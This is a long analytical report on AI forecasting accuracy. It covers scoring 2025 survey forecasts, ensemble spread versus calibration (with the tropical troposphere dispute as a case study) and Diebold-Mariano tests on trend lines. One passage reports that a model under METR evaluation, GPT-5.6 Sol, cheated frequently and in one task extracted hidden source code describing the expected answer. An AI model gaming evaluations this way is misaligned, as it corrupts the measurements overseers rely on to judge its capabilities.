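Pimpale and colleagues gave 95% intervals to show the uncertainty in their model's forecasts of when agents would reach certain scores. For a RE-Bench score of 1, the central estimate was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, exceeded 1 on the five tasks about a year before the central estimate but inside the interval. The interval was nearly eight years wide, so the date was likely to fall inside it.

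The forecast intervals for reaching 90% were October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified (central estimate March 2026) and April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench (central estimate December 2026). Scores on both benchmarks were still below 90% at the end of 2025, as the central estimates implied. The Cybench forecast was right about this but still missed the end-of-2025 score by 16 points.

Metaculus had some of the same questions, but a copy of its page from February 2025 shows only three or four forecasters on each. Their forecast of 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified was closer to the result than the survey's or the model's. But it had moved by 12 points in a week, so it is weak evidence of what a larger Metaculus crowd would have predicted.

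### Why the survey missed on the benchmarks

Epoch AI suggests two reasons why the median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some pointed to how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that looked good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Another likely reason is that the survey's starting score was out of date. The survey gave 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain in percentage points, their median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

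Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have had the opposite problem. Epoch AI lists respondents' reasons for forecasting high scores: reasoning models suit coding tasks, companies train specifically for this benchmark, and scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these reasons broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%. But many respondents started from o3's reported 71.7%, which Binksmith and colleagues didn't count because it was the best of five attempts. Among single attempts, the only kind they accepted, the best score was still 70% in May 2025.

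Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems limited the scores, since it puts the error rate at 5% to 10%. In its own tests, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model. The median forecast of 88% looks very ambitious, because a single model would have had to solve more problems than all those models had solved between them.

On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. The best score was 2% before o3 and about 24% after it. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was close to the outcome partly because the survey happened to include about one early respondent for every two late ones.

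On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the survey's median forecast was 60%, up from a starting score of 24.5%. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6. A major update in July 2025 also changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so respondents had forecast scores on a somewhat different test.

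### Revenue, risk and public concern

The survey's largest miss outside the benchmarks was on revenue. Respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. The survey also supplied annualised figures, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth rate would have reached the same answer whichever measure they had in mind.

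The outdated starting figure mattered more. The survey's starting total of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion and cut the error from 0.93 doublings to 0.48. If respondents would have kept the same growth rate, about half of the error therefore came from the starting figure. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

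The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. Respondents gave a median probability of 60% for a rise in cybersecurity risk, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

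Epoch AI attributes the CBRN miss mainly to respondents underestimating how much a model could help people without expert knowledge. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also included giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

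Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many of them picked a round number. This result and the error in the revenue forecast count against any simple claim that AI enthusiasts overestimate AI's effects on the world.

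Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. The share of valid intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven questions with intervals, the pooled share was about 77%, close to the intended 80%. But those 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, so a different result on one question could change the pooled share noticeably (see *Comparing the spread of forecasts with the outcome*).

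### Did people with shorter timelines forecast better?

Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the five benchmark questions, the first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.39).

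The AI Futures Project says that accurate benchmark forecasts from people with a median date of 2030 would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. The inference is naive because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and had a median date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how much one can infer from benchmarks about progress towards human-level AI. Five benchmark results from one year can't settle that disagreement, however accurately either side predicts them.

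### Grading the forecasts partway through

Binksmith and colleagues published an interim check on 8 May 2025, about a third of the way through the year. It was most useful for benchmarks with new results. The best accepted score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 62% at the end of December to 70%. At that pace it would have reached about 85% by the end of the year, so a reader could already suspect, correctly, that the forecast of 88% was too high. On OSWorld, AI agents had covered about half the distance to the median forecast of 60%, which suggested, also correctly, that this forecast was too low.

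According to the check, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human expert on five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. The experts' median score across all seven was 0.66 after eight hours. The o4-mini result alone gave little reason to expect a year-end score of 1.1 rather than 0.73. On Cybench, where the survey had its largest error, nobody had yet published a score for o3. The organisers still expected a considerable improvement, because o3 had scored 58% on OpenAI's own hacking tests, compared with 23% for o1.

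By May, OpenAI had raised its risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and the survey's average Brier score on those two questions was 0.14. Binksmith and colleagues expected the CBRN question to have no valid answer, since OpenAI had changed its risk framework in April. The question later resolved as Yes, which worsened the average to 0.26.

On questions like these, forecasters who gave high probabilities tend to look better at an interim check than they will at the end of the year. This is because an event that happens in February settles a question about the whole year immediately, but an event that hasn't happened by May may still happen by December.

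The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and can't be fully scored until the year is over. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, graded some of her separate predictions as of 13 August in *hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would be able to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play.

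## Comparing the spread of forecasts with the outcome

A chart that combines several forecasts usually has a shaded band around their average, and readers check whether the outcome falls inside it. The band may show how far apart the forecasts' central estimates are, the uncertainty in each forecast, or how precisely the analyst has estimated the average. The same outcome can fall inside one of these bands and far outside another. Calculations below without a named source were done for this report.

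### Three bands around one average

Suppose nine methods forecast a time horizon. Three centre on 4 hours, three on 8 and three on 16, and each gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| What the band shows | Hours |
|---|---|
| Range of the central estimates | 4 to 16 |
| 80% interval of a method centred on 8 hours | 3.3 to 19.4 |
| 80% interval of all nine forecasts combined | 2.5 to 26 |
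| Average of the central estimates, plus or minus two standard errors | 5.4 to 11.9 |

The combined forecast in the third row is a mixture. To draw from it, pick one of the methods at random and then draw an outcome from that method's distribution. The law of total variance gives the variance of the result:

Var(Y) = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

M is the number of methods, μᵢ and σᵢ are the centre and standard deviation of method i, and μ̄ is the average of the centres. The first sum is the uncertainty within the methods, and the second is the disagreement between them. In this example the sums are 1 and 0.67, so the total variance is 1.67 and the standard deviation is 1.29 doublings.

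The standard error in the last row is the standard deviation of the central estimates divided by √M. It estimates how much the average would move if the analyst had used nine other methods of the same kind. With 900 methods in the same proportions, the last band would shrink to between 7.7 and 8.3 hours, but the 80% interval of the mixture would still be 2.5 to 26 hours. An outcome of 14 hours would be far outside the narrow band, even though a third of the methods had central estimates of 16 hours.

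*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly half of the total variance in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between experts. A band that shows only the spread of the experts' central estimates would therefore be too narrow, with about 71% of the total standard deviation.

The range of a few medians is an even worse guide. With normal distributions and the half-and-half split that Murphy and colleagues found, the outcome will fall outside the range of three randomly chosen panelists' medians about 60% of the time, even if the panel's combined distribution is exactly right.

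Averaging within groups hides even more of the spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100, is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The medians are only three years apart, but the experts' forecast gives a 25% chance of a date up to 2039 and a 25% chance of a date after 2065.

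Some disagreement among forecasters comes from how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. They also find substantial disagreement among people who use the same definition and have the same information.

### The dispute over tropical temperatures

In 2007 and 2008, climate scientists argued about which band to use. Climate models predict that the lower atmosphere in the tropics will warm faster than the surface. In 2007, Douglass and colleagues compared 20th-century simulations with satellite and weather-balloon records and concluded that the two differed by a statistically significant amount. Singer, a co-author, also claimed that the result falsified human-caused greenhouse warming. Santer, Thorne and colleagues replied in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical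 troposphere* (2008) that the test was invalid.

Douglass and colleagues divided the gap between the climate models' average trend and the observed trend by the standard error of the average. Santer and colleagues reran this test on 19 models for 1979 to 1999. The models' average trend in the lower atmosphere was 0.215 °C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.092 between models, so the standard error was 0.092/√19 = 0.021. They compared that average with two satellite datasets, from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) and the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH).

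| Satellite data | Observed trend, °C per decade | Gap from the models' average | Gap in standard errors of the average | Gap after adding observational uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.166 | 0.049 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| UAH | 0.060 | 0.155 | 7.16 | 1.11 |

By the usual rule, a gap of more than about two standard errors is significant, so the original test rejects the models on both datasets. But the test treats the observed trend as exactly the long-term response to greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The real atmosphere has only one history, and its trend also depends on when El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, happened to occur. Five runs of one Japanese climate model, with the same physics and outside influences, gave trends from 0.042 to 0.371 °C per decade.

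Santer and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty of the observed trend. Warm months tend to follow warm months, so the 252 months of RSS data carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. Allowing for this gives a standard error of 0.132, about six times that of the models' average. They divided the gap by both uncertainties combined:

d = (b̄ − b_obs)/√(s²/19 + s_obs²).

Here b̄ is the models' average trend, b_obs is the observed trend, s is the standard deviation between models, and s_obs is the standard error of the observed trend. For UAH, the test statistic is 0.155/√(0.021² + 0.138²) = 1.11, which isn't significant. Almost all of the change comes from s_obs, which is 0.138 here.

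They also compared individual simulations with the observations. Of 49 runs from the 19 models, 47 had trends within two standard errors of the RSS trend. When they tested each run separately at the 5% level, none differed significantly from RSS and one differed significantly from UAH. Unlike the standard error of the models' average, this comparison accounts for the spread of individual runs. Even ignoring observational uncertainty, the UAH trend is only 1.7 standard deviations below the models' average, so judging it against the models' spread would alone have reversed the conclusion.

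The clearest evidence against the original test comes from artificial data. Santer and colleagues generated 19 random series from one statistical process, treated one as the observations and the other 18 as models, and repeated this many times. A valid test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the time. The original test rejected 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% with 100. The corrected test stayed within one or two percentage points of the proper rate.

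More models made the false alarms worse because the test overstates the gap by a factor that grows with the number of models. If every trend has standard deviation σ, the gap between one trend and the average of 18 others has standard deviation σ√(1 + 1/18). The test divides the gap by σ/√18, so the result is √19, or about 4.4, times too large. With 100 series, it is 10 times too large. For normally distributed trends, these factors imply false alarm rates of 63% and 84%, close to the simulated rates.

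The corrected test has its own weakness, because it could detect only large errors in the models' average trend. An observed trend of zero would have given a ratio of about 1.6, which is still not significant. By this calculation, the test would have rejected the models' average only if the observations had shown cooling of at least about 0.07 °C per decade. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models were right about the trend.

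Santer and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test on the difference between surface and atmospheric warming. El Niño warms both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise and reduces the standard error to about 0.04. The models' average still agreed with the RSS data in all four comparisons, but the test rejected it in all four comparisons with UAH data, with ratios between 2.7 and 3.5. RSS had recently revised its trend from 0.130 to 0.166 after changing how it adjusted for biases between satellites. The result therefore depended on the dataset as well as the test.

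It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI forecasts. Someone could average Epoch AI's eight curves, calculate the standard error of the average, and declare all eight wrong when the next model missed the average by more than two standard errors. Such misses would be common because individual models scatter around any trend, and adding more curves would make them even more common.

### What a calibrated ensemble looks like

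A forecast is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as its probabilities imply. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast's intervals, which should be about 80% for 80% intervals. With n independent outcomes, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 15 percentage points for seven outcomes. Even if the forecaster is calibrated, there is a 15% chance that at least three of the seven outcomes fall outside the intervals and a 3% chance that at least four do. Intervals that are too wide are also hard to detect, since a calibrated forecaster has a 21% chance that all seven outcomes fall inside. That chance drops below 5% only with 14 or more outcomes.

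Coverage doesn't measure where the outcome falls inside the interval. The probability integral transform (PIT) does, because it is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, u = F(y). If the outcome is 12 hours, the PIT value is 0.95 for forecaster A from the section on scoring and 0.79 for forecaster B, whose distribution is wider. Over many calibrated forecasts, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They pile up at both ends if the distributions are too narrow and in the middle if the distributions are too wide. A pile at one end means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

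The rank histogram does the same for an ensemble with a limited number of members. For each outcome, the analyst sorts the M forecasts and records which of the M + 1 slots between and beyond them the outcome falls into. Over many outcomes, each slot should receive an equal share. A U shape means that the ensemble is too narrow, a hump that it is too wide, and a slope that it is biased.

This comparison can be made for two outcomes using the three curves refitted in the section on backtests. The curves predicted 158.5, 159.4 and 162.5 ECI points for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. For Claude Fable 5 they predicted 160.2, 161.1 and 165.3, and it scored 162.5. Both outcomes fall in the third of the four slots. Two outcomes are too few to show any shape, and they aren't independent, because the forecasts came from the same three fits.

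A rank histogram also requires each member to be a possible outcome, like one run of a climate model, but a fitted curve or a panelist's median is the centre of a range of possible outcomes. The histogram for a set of medians should therefore look somewhat U-shaped even when the forecasters are calibrated. To avoid this, the analyst can draw one random value from each forecaster's distribution and rank the outcome among those values.

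The last check compares the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. Suppose the members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The outcome then varies around the distribution's centre with variance s², and the mean of the members varies around it with variance s²/M, so

E[(f̄ − y)²] = s²(1 + 1/M).

The variance among the three curves averages 5.9, so their mean should have an RMSE of √(5.9 × 4/3) = 2.8 points. The actual RMSE was 1.1, which makes the curves look too far apart, but with two independent, normally distributed errors, an RMSE this small would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

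The last column of the next table shows roughly how many outcomes each check needs for an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence at the 5% significance level. The table assumes that outcomes are independent and normally distributed, and that forecasters' errors are 1.5 times as large as their stated standard deviations imply.

| Check | If calibrated | If overconfident | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
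| Coverage of 80% intervals | 80% inside | 61% inside | about 40 |
| PIT, counting the lowest and highest tenths | 10% in each | 20% in each | about 40 |
| Rank histogram with three members | 25% in each slot | 31% in each outer slot | about 200 |
| Error of the mean against the spread, large ensemble | RMSE equals the spread | RMSE is 1.5 times the spread | about 22 |

The first two rows need the same number of outcomes because the outer tenths of the PIT are the outcomes outside the 80% interval. The last check needs fewer because it uses the exact size of each error. Seven models set records in the year after GPT-5. At that rate, collecting 22 outcomes would take about three years and collecting 200 would take almost 30, even if every release were independent.

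Passing a check doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Opposite errors on different types of question can cancel out, as they did in the Metaculus tournament. Very wide distributions can also be calibrated while giving almost no guidance. An analyst with enough outcomes should repeat the checks for each type of question and also look at the average score.

### When the methods share an error

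For any outcome, the error of an average forecast has an exact relation to the errors of its members. Write each member's error as its distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the M members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (fᵢ − f̄), which is zero by the definition of the mean. What remains can be rearranged as

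(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their variance. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's work of 1994. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the three curves missed by −3.2, −2.3 and +0.8 points. Their average squared error is 5.39 and their variance is 2.94, which leaves 2.45, the square of the mean's miss of 1.57. (The variance here divides by M. The check on spread above divides by M − 1.)

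The mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The mean can still do worse than the best member. Here the quadratic missed by half as much as the mean, though nobody knew in advance that it would be closest.

Only the last term of the identity, the variance of the forecasts, is known before the outcome. It measures how much averaging reduces the error, but doesn't measure how large the individual forecasts' errors are. If all the forecasts are nearly the same, the variance is close to zero and the mean is about as wrong as each forecast, whether the error is half a point or ten points.

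A simple model shows how far the spread can mislead. Suppose each method's error is c + uᵢ, where c is an error that all methods share and uᵢ is the method's own. If these are independent with variances τ² and ω², the spread reflects only ω², while the mean's expected squared error is

τ² + ω²/M.

If eight methods share an error with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 1 point, their forecasts will typically be about 1 point apart. The standard error of their mean, calculated from that spread, will be 0.35 points, but the mean's RMSE will be 2.03. Adding 92 more methods of the same kind would lower the RMSE only to 2.00.

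AI forecasts can share errors in many ways. Every curve fitted in June 2024 used data from before reasoning models. The survey and the statistical model that forecast Cybench for the end of 2025 were only four points apart, and both missed by at least 16. Sarma and colleagues say that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. They say this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal, though all the methods have significant limitations. The agreement adds less if the methods are not fully independent.

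Forecasters can also share an error because of the measure they use. They may all predict METR's time horizon correctly and still be wrong about what AI can do at work. Naam argues that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Comparing those extrapolations with each other could not have revealed the difference.

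Aitchison and colleagues measured how much combining similar forecasters improves their score. They had five AI models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions about world events from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro scored at most about 0.6 points higher on Metaculus's baseline scale than the better of the two alone. Including the fine-tuned model as well added about 2.7 points.

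They then searched for the five forecasts that scored best together, and measured how much the score fell when they excluded one model and searched again. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only third in accuracy by itself. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other.

The exact figures are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. Their measure of diversity compares the models' probabilities instead of their errors, so it can rate two good forecasters as similar simply because both are right. The experiment supports looking for forecasters who make different mistakes, though a short record makes it hard to choose how to weight them (see *How much a short window can show*).

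### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panels

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that value and the 255 days from 20 April to 31 December.

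| Group | Median forecast, hours | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Implied doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 | 1.18 | 216 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 | 1.22 | 209 |
| Public | 3.0 | 1.00 | 255 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That is just inside the range of the three medians, and anyone who answered in the last few days could have known the figure.

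The result is also provisional, because the question is about the best value by the end of the year, and a later model can raise that value but not lower it. METR had added no other model to its chart by 13 August. In June, METR (2026) had started to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If the November update by Kinniment and colleagues or a later measurement produces a higher accepted value, that value will replace 3 hours 6 minutes.

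A modest rise would take the outcome out of the range of forecasts. METR's 50% time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and METR says that the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. At that pace, 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May would become about 11 hours by 31 December. At half the pace, it would become nearly 6 hours. These figures aren't predictions, because a single model can be ahead of the trend. All three groups expected growth at only about half to two thirds of the earlier rate, and their forecasts could all be too low even though they agree closely.

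The outcome could also be revised down. Another 20% correction, the size of METR's largest in March 2026, would put Claude Mythos Preview at about 2.5 hours, below all three medians. If sampling error makes this measurement as noisy as the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 hours. That is too wide to show which group was closest, because the highest and lowest medians are only 0.22 doublings apart.

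The Institute's summary gives only the medians for this question, without intervals. It therefore shows that the range of the groups' medians contained the value reported in May, but not whether the forecasters' stated intervals did. If an expert with a median of 3.4 hours had given a normal distribution in doublings, an 80% interval reaching 11 hours would have needed a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings. The lower end of that interval would have been about 1.1 hours, which is below the existing record. Forecasts of a future record should be lopsided, with little probability below the current value and a long tail above it.

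A prediction market shows that forecasters disagreed more than the medians suggest. On 19 April, the day before the survey opened, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance that METR would report an 80% horizon of at least 3 hours during 2026. The public's median of 3 hours implies a chance of about 50%. Assuming a standard deviation of half a doubling, the experts' median implies a 64% chance, and the market's price implies a median of about 4.4 hours. The value reported in May was just above 3 hours, which favoured the market, but a single event is weak evidence about calibration.

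The three groups also agreed much less about when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. Their median forecasts of the best horizon at the end of 2026 were half an hour apart, but their median dates for reaching 8 hours were 2028 for the superforecasters, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Together, the experts' two medians imply 1.2 doublings in the last eight months of 2026 and another 1.2 over the next three or four years. The two medians may come from different people, so it is possible that no individual expert expected such an abrupt slowdown.

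## Testing whether one method beat another

In any short record, one method will have the lower average error, even if the methods are equally good. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey's error may be lower only by luck. Formal tests estimate how often luck alone would produce a gap that large. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this reference.

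### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each outcome t, the analyst subtracts one method's loss from the other's to get the loss differential:

dₜ = L(e₂ₜ) − L(e₁ₜ).

Here e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ are the two forecast errors and L is the loss, for example the squared error. A positive differential means that method 1 did better. If the methods are equally accurate in the long run, the differentials average zero, so the test compares their observed mean d̄ with its standard error:

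DM = d̄/√(ω̂²/T), where ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁).

T is the number of outcomes and γ̂₀ is the ordinary variance of the differentials. The other terms are autocovariances, which measure how far differentials one step apart, two steps apart and so on move together:

γ̂ⱼ = (1/T) Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄).

The number of terms depends on the lead time h, counted in steps. Some of the same unexpected events can affect two forecasts made less than h steps apart, so their errors can be correlated even if both forecasters used all the information they had. Positive correlation between neighbouring differentials increases ω̂² and shrinks the test statistic.

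In large samples, DM follows the standard normal distribution if the two methods are equally accurate. A value beyond ±1.96 is then significant at the 5% level. In small samples the test rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore proposed multiplying the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T]

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution on T − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-step forecasts (h = 1), the corrected test is the ordinary t-test of whether the differentials average zero.

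### Two forecasts for early 2026

Epoch AI's ECI table of September 2026 lists nine record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025). A straight line fitted to them rises 13.1 points a year. Suppose a rival forecaster had started from GPT-5.2 Pro's score and expected progress to fall back to 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI reports for non-reasoning models. Four more models set records by June 2026.

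| Model | Observed ECI | Fitted line | Rival | Squared error, line | Squared error, rival | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 156.24 | 155.99 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 157.24 | 156.45 | 1.72 | 4.41 | 2.69 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 159.00 | 157.25 | 7.37 | 19.85 | 12.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 160.68 | 158.03 | 3.24 | 19.83 | 16.59 |

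The line was closer all four times. Its RMSE is 1.8 points, against 3.3 for the rival. The differentials have a mean of 7.95 and a standard deviation of 7.86, so the standard error of the mean is 7.86/√4 = 3.93, and

t = 7.95/3.93 = 2.02.

With 3 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.14. If the two methods were equally accurate and the test's assumptions held, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven.

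The result here depends on the small-sample correction. Without it, the statistic is 2.34 and the normal table gives p = 0.02, which many people would report as clear evidence that one method beat the other. But four differentials give a very poor estimate of their variance, and the t distribution allows for that. With 3 degrees of freedom, the statistic has to exceed 3.18, compared with 1.96 in a large sample.

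The differentials are also very uneven. The two forecasts were a quarter of a point apart for GPT-5.3 Codex, so that outcome could barely distinguish them. The last two outcomes account for more than 90% of the total. If the last differential had been twice as large, the result would have been less significant, because the mean would have risen to 12.1 but the standard error would have risen by a larger proportion, reducing t to 1.6.

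### Whether AI releases meet the assumptions

The Diebold-Mariano test makes assumptions only about the loss differential (the difference between the two forecasts' losses), not about where the forecasts came from. It can therefore compare a survey with a fitted curve, or a prediction market with one person's guess. Diebold stresses this advantage.

One is that its expected value stays the same throughout the evaluation window. In the example it can't, because the forecasts move apart. For squared errors,

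d = (f₁ − f₂)(2y − f₁ − f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two forecasts and y is the outcome. The first factor grows from 0.25 points for GPT-5.3 Codex to 2.65 for Claude Fable 5. Any two trend lines with different slopes have this problem when someone scores them from a single origin. A fixed lead time, with new forecasts after each release, would mostly avoid it. A break in trend, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can still change which method is better halfway through. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, address comparisons of that kind, but four releases are too few to reveal a change in relative accuracy.

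The correlation between two differentials must also depend only on how many steps separate them. AI companies don't release models on a schedule, so the steps vary in length. Among the 13 models in the example, the gap between successive records ranges from 16 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3) to 104 days (o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro).

The variance has to be finite and above zero. This usually holds for the ECI. It can fail for raw time horizons if a few very large values dominate the average, and it fails if the two methods always give the same forecast. Finally, the normal approximation requires a large sample and correlations that fade over time. Fitted AI trends have only a handful of outcomes, and the same fit influences all of them.

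Diebold defends the stationarity assumption (constant mean, variance and correlations) as a useful approximation. He argues that forecasters draw on much of the same information, so instability in their errors may cancel in the differential. It cancels completely if a surprise adds the same amount to both losses, but when forecasts differ, a surprise changes their squared errors by different amounts. If every score in the table had been 2 points higher, the four differentials would have risen by 1.0, 3.2, 7.0 and 10.6. Diebold also recommends plotting the differentials and checking their autocorrelations, which is useful with a record of 50 outcomes but not much help with only four.

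### Correlated errors

The forecasts for the four outcomes in the example all come from one fitted line, whose slope has a standard error of about 1 point a year. If the estimated slope is too low by that much, all four forecasts are too low, by amounts that rise from 0.6 to 1.0 points. The rival method's forecasts all start from GPT-5.2 Pro's score. A single chance error in the slope or in that score can therefore affect every row of the table.

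Treating the forecasts as two steps ahead adds the first autocovariance to the variance. The corrected statistic drops to 1.13 and the p-value rises to 0.34. But Claude Fable 5 was the fourth record after the origin, so h, the number of steps ahead, should arguably be 4. The statistic is then undefined. With four outcomes and all three autocovariances, ω̂² is always zero because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, and the correction factor is also zero.

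The test also fails in less extreme cases. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts. For forecasts six steps ahead, the estimated variance was negative about 20% of the time with 16 outcomes and more than 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which automatically makes the result significant. Under this rule, a test meant to wrongly find a difference 10% of the time did so almost half the time in the worst simulations.

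For forecasts more than one step ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which estimates the variance from the slowest waves in the differentials. In the version for very few outcomes, it uses only the wave that completes one cycle over the whole window:

ω̂² = [(Σ dₜ cos(2πt/T))² + (Σ dₜ sin(2πt/T))²]/T.

This variance estimate can't be negative. A drift in the differentials enlarges the slow wave, which raises the estimate. The analyst compares √T d̄/ω̂ with the t distribution on 2 degrees of freedom. For the four ECI outcomes, the statistic is 1.71 and p = 0.23. The smallest samples in the simulations had eight outcomes, so even this test hasn't been shown to be reliable with four.

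The next table repeats the comparison from two earlier origins to show how much the allowance for correlation matters. Each time, the line uses only record-setting reasoning models up to the origin, and the rival forecast rises 6 points a year from the latest of them.

| Last model in the fit | Outcomes | RMSE, line | RMSE, rival | p, ordinary t-test | p, Coroneo-Iacone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
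| o3-pro (June 2025) | 8 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

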